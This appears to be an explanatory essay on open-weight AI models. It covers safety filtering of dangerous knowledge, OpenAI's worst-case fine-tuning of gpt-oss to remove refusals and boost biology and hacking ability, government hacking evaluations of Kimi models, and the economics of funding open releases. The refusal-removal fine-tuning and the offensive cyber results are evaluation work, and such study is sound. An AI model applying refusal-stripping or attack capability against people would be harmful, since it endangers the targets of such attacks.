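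Predicting a virology paper mostly requires ordinary English and general science, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge survived. Removing a subject had a larger effect as the model's size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The evidence that GRAM resists hostile fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence for filtering. The researchers used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether post-training would blur the separation between modules. Some abilities may be impossible to separate. For example, a model that is very good at finding faults in software may need little else to exploit them.

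### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that can't rely on safeguards can at least test what its model could do without them. Testing only the version it plans to release may lead it to underestimate the model's abilities. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer.

Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to train the model to stop refusing requests, and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release the resulting weights.

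OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the model to what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability. Fine-tuning reduced refusals almost to zero without harming general ability. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model now answered questions it had previously refused. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3, a closed model below the High threshold, on only one test, by one point. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI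 judged this advance small enough to allow the release.

The model's hacking scores barely changed. It managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses in an agent rather than gaps in its security knowledge. The result is a poor guide to newer open models because their developers have worked hard on those weaknesses.

OpenAI's approach is much more informative than counting refusals, but it can still underestimate what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not fine-tune the rival open models either, so they could not compare worst cases. They also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to existing models, because small advances could each pass that test and together reach a dangerous level.

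### Official tests of Kimi K3 and its successor

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment covers two kinds of hacking. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known faults in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In The Last Ones, it attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

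| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most severe kind of attack, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was therefore better at hacking than the best earlier open model, but well behind frontier closed models. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the model could set off alarms without consequences.

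The institutes tested K3 as Moonshot offered it and did not try to improve it by fine-tuning, so their evaluation does not estimate the worst case. Fine-tuning K3 to remove refusals would have made little difference, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. Moonshot published the weights in November, and on 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 is one of the two models the US government forced offline in June. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

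Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and an open-weight model matched it on these tests about five months later. In July AISI had estimated that open-weight models usually trail closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. Governments can use such estimates to warn organisations how long they have to strengthen their defences. But AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro after the weights were public, too late to influence the release.

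### Attackers and defenders

The July letter that Nvidia signed argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, while Amodei doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

Safety research provides the strongest evidence for the letter's side. Cao's team could examine 138 fine-tuned models because the eight chat models underlying them were available to modify, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Open models also help security teams that a closed provider has not approved to use its less restricted models. In software, a defender who finds a fault can also fix it for everyone who installs the update.

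The results for K3.1 Pro are the best evidence for the opposing view. On the institute's new networks, it matched a tightly controlled American model from June, and a criminal can now download it and use it for hacking without having to remove any refusals. But the tests didn't measure how much K3.1 Pro would help a team defending the same network, so they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

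AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. The lag favours defenders only if they get that access and act within a few months, but many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

In biology, attackers may have a more lasting advantage. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei cites as evidence Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. The official assessment of K3 covered only hacking, so it provides no evidence about biological attacks, the danger that worries him most.

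In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander says he expects a small AI-assisted bioterrorist attack before a catastrophic one. He notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will ban open models after the first small success. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improving so fast, that there might be no small attack first. A ban after the first attack would also leave the model that the attacker used on other people's machines, even though it would stop new releases, and he doesn't address this problem.

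## Who pays for the next base model

New releases could also stop because nobody wants to pay for them. Cursor and Harvey could build on K2.5 and K3 because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining and the research behind it. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, both companies could keep training the models they have. But their products would probably fall behind as closed models improved, however good their environments and graders were.

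### Why companies give weights away

A company that publishes weights loses some of the income it could earn by selling access, so it needs to benefit in another way. According to *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), Alibaba uses its free models to attract customers for its closed ones. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run and train models. Some product companies, such as the software maker JetBrains, publish small specialised models because their customers pay for the product around the model. They train these models partly to protect themselves against losing access to closed ones.

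Moonshot has no chips to sell. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, says that companies like Moonshot can earn money by running models in the cloud, selling agent platforms and offering fine-tuning. Other hosts can sell the same services, which is presumably why K3's licence restricts larger hosts.

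A release can also hold down rivals' prices. A company that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising, loses little when the price of models falls. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once argued that publishing a model gives away little because rivals have others almost as good (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). Publishing probably also helps with hiring, because researchers can show their work outside the company, but the benefit is hard to measure.

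### An estimate of the return

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to separate the immediate benefits of openness to a company from the later ones. They used monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI.

Their economic model has two stages. First, each company decides how open to make its model. Jamison and Yu scored this from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for the weights, licence, data, architecture, and ease of fine-tuning and running the model. Developers then choose which model to build on, and their work helps the company improve its next one. The estimated equation for the next model's quality is roughly

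q_next = 0.51q + 0.0005D + 0.034 ln S + other effects

where q is the current model's score on a benchmark index from 0 to 1, D is the number of developers who have built on it, and S is the size of the next model. The other effects are lasting differences between companies and chance.

A company that chooses well will open its model until the cost of opening it slightly further equals the benefit:

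marginal cost = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

Jamison and Yu find that the short-term benefit, which comes from having more users now, covers less than half of the current cost. The companies must therefore expect most of their return to come later, from having a better model. Alibaba was the only company with a clearly positive short-term benefit, which fits its use of free models to sell other services.

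They also find that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models improve. In their equation for adoption, the effect of openness is

6.45 − 14.92q

This value is about 3.9 for the median model, which has a quality score of 0.17, but it is negative for models that score above 0.43. The best model in the data scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that developers gain less from having the weights of the strongest models because few can run them on their own machines. If so, companies near the frontier have less reason to release their weights.

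However, the study offers little evidence on why a company publishes weights at all. Every model in the data received full marks for its weights, so the differences in openness come from licences, documentation and the other items. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that they left out closed models and the decision to enter the market.

The learning effect is also small. The average model in that part of the data had about 24 developers building on it, which would raise the next model's quality by 0.012, or about 5% of the average score. Even that gain may not come from learning, because a company with plenty of money and talent is likely to attract developers and improve its models anyway.

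The split between present and future benefits depends on a weak step in the method. Nobody outside the companies can observe what openness costs them, so Jamison and Yu inferred the cost from the companies' choices, assuming that each extra user was immediately worth 2.5 units to the company. They then used the inferred cost to re-estimate the value of a user and got 0.03. Repeating the calculation until the two values agreed was numerically unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 also gave much lower final values, and future benefits still dominated.

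The equations have no separate terms for hiring, pressure on rivals or government support, so the estimate of future benefits may include their effects. The paper therefore gives some reason to think that immediate income does not explain openness, but only weak evidence that outsiders' work repays the cost.

### The case for a consortium

Nathan Lambert doubts that many companies can wait for a return that comes mostly in the future. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he predicts that more companies will release small models that are easy to fine-tune, while fewer will release models near the frontier. The cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and a company that has spent billions can earn more by keeping the model closed. He expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai's GLM models) to show signs of financial trouble in the coming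 years if they do not change strategy.

Lambert saw recent high-profile departures from Alibaba's Qwen team and Ai2 as early signs of this pressure, and compared them to Meta's earlier move away from Llama. Departures are ambiguous evidence, since people leave successful laboratories too. In July, Alibaba announced that its next big model would be open-weight, which Lambert called a big change.

He proposes that the companies that depend on open models pay for one together. He calls a consortium the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier. If a model cost $2 billion, ten members would each pay $200 million, or fifty would each pay $40 million. Members could influence decisions such as the model's size and get early access to prepare their own software.

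These privileges would have to be worth the fee, because a company that didn't pay could download the same weights later for free. An exclusive period long enough to justify $200 million might leave the model out of date by the time everyone else received it.

Lambert himself says he dislikes consortia and instinctively expects this one to fail, because a good model needs a team that concentrates on its own needs instead of trying to serve every user. Cursor and Harvey, for instance, could easily disagree about how much of the training data should be code. A reader of the essay added that members would still keep their best training methods to themselves. Laboratories already avoid repeating some research by reading one another's reports, which does not require them to agree on a single model.

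He nevertheless thinks economic pressure will make a consortium inevitable. The need alone does not guarantee one, because companies might instead accept older open models, pay a developer such as Moonshot for a licence, or go back to closed providers.

### Nvidia's coalition

Nvidia has started something similar but is providing most of the resources itself. On 16 March, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition with eight founding members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines. Nvidia and Mistral would develop the first base model and train it on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members would contribute data, tests and expertise, mainly for post-training. Cursor offered evaluation datasets and information about its product's requirements for a model, and the Indian company Sarvam offered experience with languages and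 speech.

Nvidia's Briski told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a frontier model is "a major investment most organizations can't make alone". But the announcement does not mention membership fees, and Lambert describes the coalition as an attempt by one wealthy company to pay for a consortium. Having one funder avoids arguments about what each member owes, but leaves the members dependent on Nvidia's plans.

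In August, the Chinese news item *英伟达研发万亿参数开源模型Nemotron 4，目标比肩全球顶尖开源模型* (钛媒体) reported that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least a trillion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor. Nvidia had raised its multi-year cloud computing commitments to $28 billion, roughly three times the figure a year earlier. Its staff thought the model might be ready by late autumn. On 1 December, Nvidia said that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the family, would arrive in early 2027 and that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition.

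Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might eventually withdraw. Its models could compete too directly with those of its largest customers. Those customers could start making their own chips, which would reduce the profits that pay for the work. Nvidia could also do so well that it decided to keep its best model closed.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta has changed its policy on openness more than once. It released the first Llama in February 2023 and several successors, then began mixing open releases with closed ones. On 10 August 2026 it returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, its larger closed model.

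Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States should make it easier for American open models to compete. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta also had commercial motives. Its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness could set the company apart, help it regain momentum and give it a political argument for government support.

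In October Meta published weights for Muse Spark itself. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion for each token and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Meta gave the much smaller Glimmer a more permissive licence, which would make sense if it wants to keep some control over its most valuable models. A company choosing Spark as a base gets an American alternative to K3, but has little assurance that Meta will publish the next version.

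Chinese developers have kept releasing large models despite Lambert's forecast. By August, BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash alongside K3 as the leading Chinese open-weight models. People's Daily calls Moonshot's November release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world, although K3 is the same size.

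The newspaper also reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November, ranking first for the 29th week in a row. That is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how much the developers earn. When another company hosts an open model, it may keep most of what the customer pays.

Moonshot and its Chinese competitors may also need less money than Lambert assumed. In a July discussion with Brand about why Chinese laboratories were keeping up, Lambert said he was coming to think that they use capital more efficiently. He illustrated this with a hypothetical next-generation model that would cost Anthropic $10 billion but Moonshot only $4 billion. Brand pointed out that these laboratories serve fewer customers, which leaves more of their chips free for research, and that their small teams concentrate on one good model. Both thought the laboratories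 had obtained many more chips in recent months, some by getting around American export restrictions.

Another explanation, from a Moonshot engineer, is that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. If so, the customers of closed laboratories indirectly help pay for open models by funding the discoveries that others follow. Distillation would add to this indirect funding, but Lambert and Brand think people exaggerate its effect. They accept that Chinese laboratories use answers from closed models in supervised fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning now matters more, and Lambert argues that using a model such as Fable to grade millions of attempts would be too slow and expensive.

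Political support could also keep releases coming when they are unprofitable. Lambert says that Xi Jinping, China's president, committed the country to openness as a strategy in a July speech. That support could end if the government decided that its best models were too valuable or dangerous to share.

### How far open models are behind

Lambert had expected closed models to pull further ahead of open ones as training became more expensive. By July he thought the gap was narrowing, but no single number of months describes it properly. Brand complained that people choose whichever benchmarks support their side.

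Composer 2.5 shows how much that choice matters. Cursor's *Composer*, the company's product page, compares it with two closed models:

| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |

Cursor's fine-tuned version of K2.5 was 13 points behind GPT-5.5 on one programming benchmark and 2 points ahead on the other. (The scores for the closed models come from their own developers.)

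How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on which dates are compared. K3 was available as a service for eleven days before the public could download and fine-tune it. Closed laboratories may use a model internally before they sell it, and keep some of their strongest models from most customers. Open models are therefore further behind the best closed models in existence than behind the best ones on sale.

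The clearest recent measurement comes from the AI Security Institute, which tested only hacking and found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model about five months older. Brand used K3 for his own programming in July and put it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 by then.

A lag of a few months is short enough for companies like Harvey to build competitive products from open models. The lag would soon grow if the main developers stopped publishing.

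### Cursor's own base

Cursor decided not to keep relying on Moonshot. After building Composer 2 and 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint, it began training "a significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops Grok. Cursor said the new model would use ten times as much total computation.

If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the run is enormous. Moonshot used about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain K2. Training by Moonshot made up 15% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, so the total was at least

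3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.15 = 2.0 × 10²⁵

operations. Ten times that is 2 × 10²⁶, or nearly 70 times as much as K2's pretraining.

The same percentages help explain why a successful company might stop using someone else's base. If the base accounts for a share b of all the computation, then pretraining an equivalent one would increase the company's own computation by

b ÷ (1 − b)

The increase would have been 33% for Composer 2, where b was about a quarter, but only 18% for Composer 2.5. As a company does more of its own training, a free base saves it a smaller share of the cost, so it gets less in return for giving up control over the data and architecture. The calculation leaves out research and the risk of a failed run, both of which could be expensive for a company that has never pretrained a large model.

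Cursor needed a partner to afford this, and it began working with SpaceXAI in April. In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch on more than 100,000 GPUs (凤凰网, *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹*, 2026). At about the same time, SpaceX announced that it was buying Cursor for $60 billion in shares (鲍, *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*). In July, SpaceXAI released the first joint model, Grok 4.5, which was probably the one Truell had described (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026).

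When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) emphasised its new access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Cursor gained a base model of its own by giving up its independence. By December SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used, and that a rival's decision about access to its models could affect whether the change succeeds.

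### Do successful users leave?

Cursor is the clearest example of a company that outgrew open base models, but its new owner already had a model laboratory and a huge data centre. Thinking Machines, in different circumstances, also built its own base model. It sold fine-tuning for other developers' open models through Tinker, then trained Inkling from scratch and published the weights, so others can use it as a base too.

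Other users have switched from one open-weight base model to another. Harvey has fine-tuned GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and K3. AI Singapore has adapted models from Meta and Google, and late last year released one based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to People's Daily. The newspaper also reports that BOE, a Chinese display-panel manufacturer, combined domestic open models with data from its production lines to detect and repair defects. BOE would gain little from pretraining a general language model, since its advantage is its knowledge of factories.

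These few cases cannot show what a typical company does. Reporters are more likely to cover a company that leaves than one that quietly keeps fine-tuning Qwen. Harvey announced Tenet only in August and may still leave. But the cost of leaving suggests that most companies will stay. Harvey trained Tenet on 150 processors, whereas Truell described a run on more than 100,000.

If so, a consortium would lose some of its best potential members. A company that can afford a tenth of the cost of a frontier model may prefer to train its own or join a company that already does. The companies with the most reason to share a base model would mostly be ones like Harvey, and it would take many of them to contribute as much as Cursor could. The Nemotron Coalition has not yet faced this problem, because Cursor promised it test data and Nvidia supplies the computing power.
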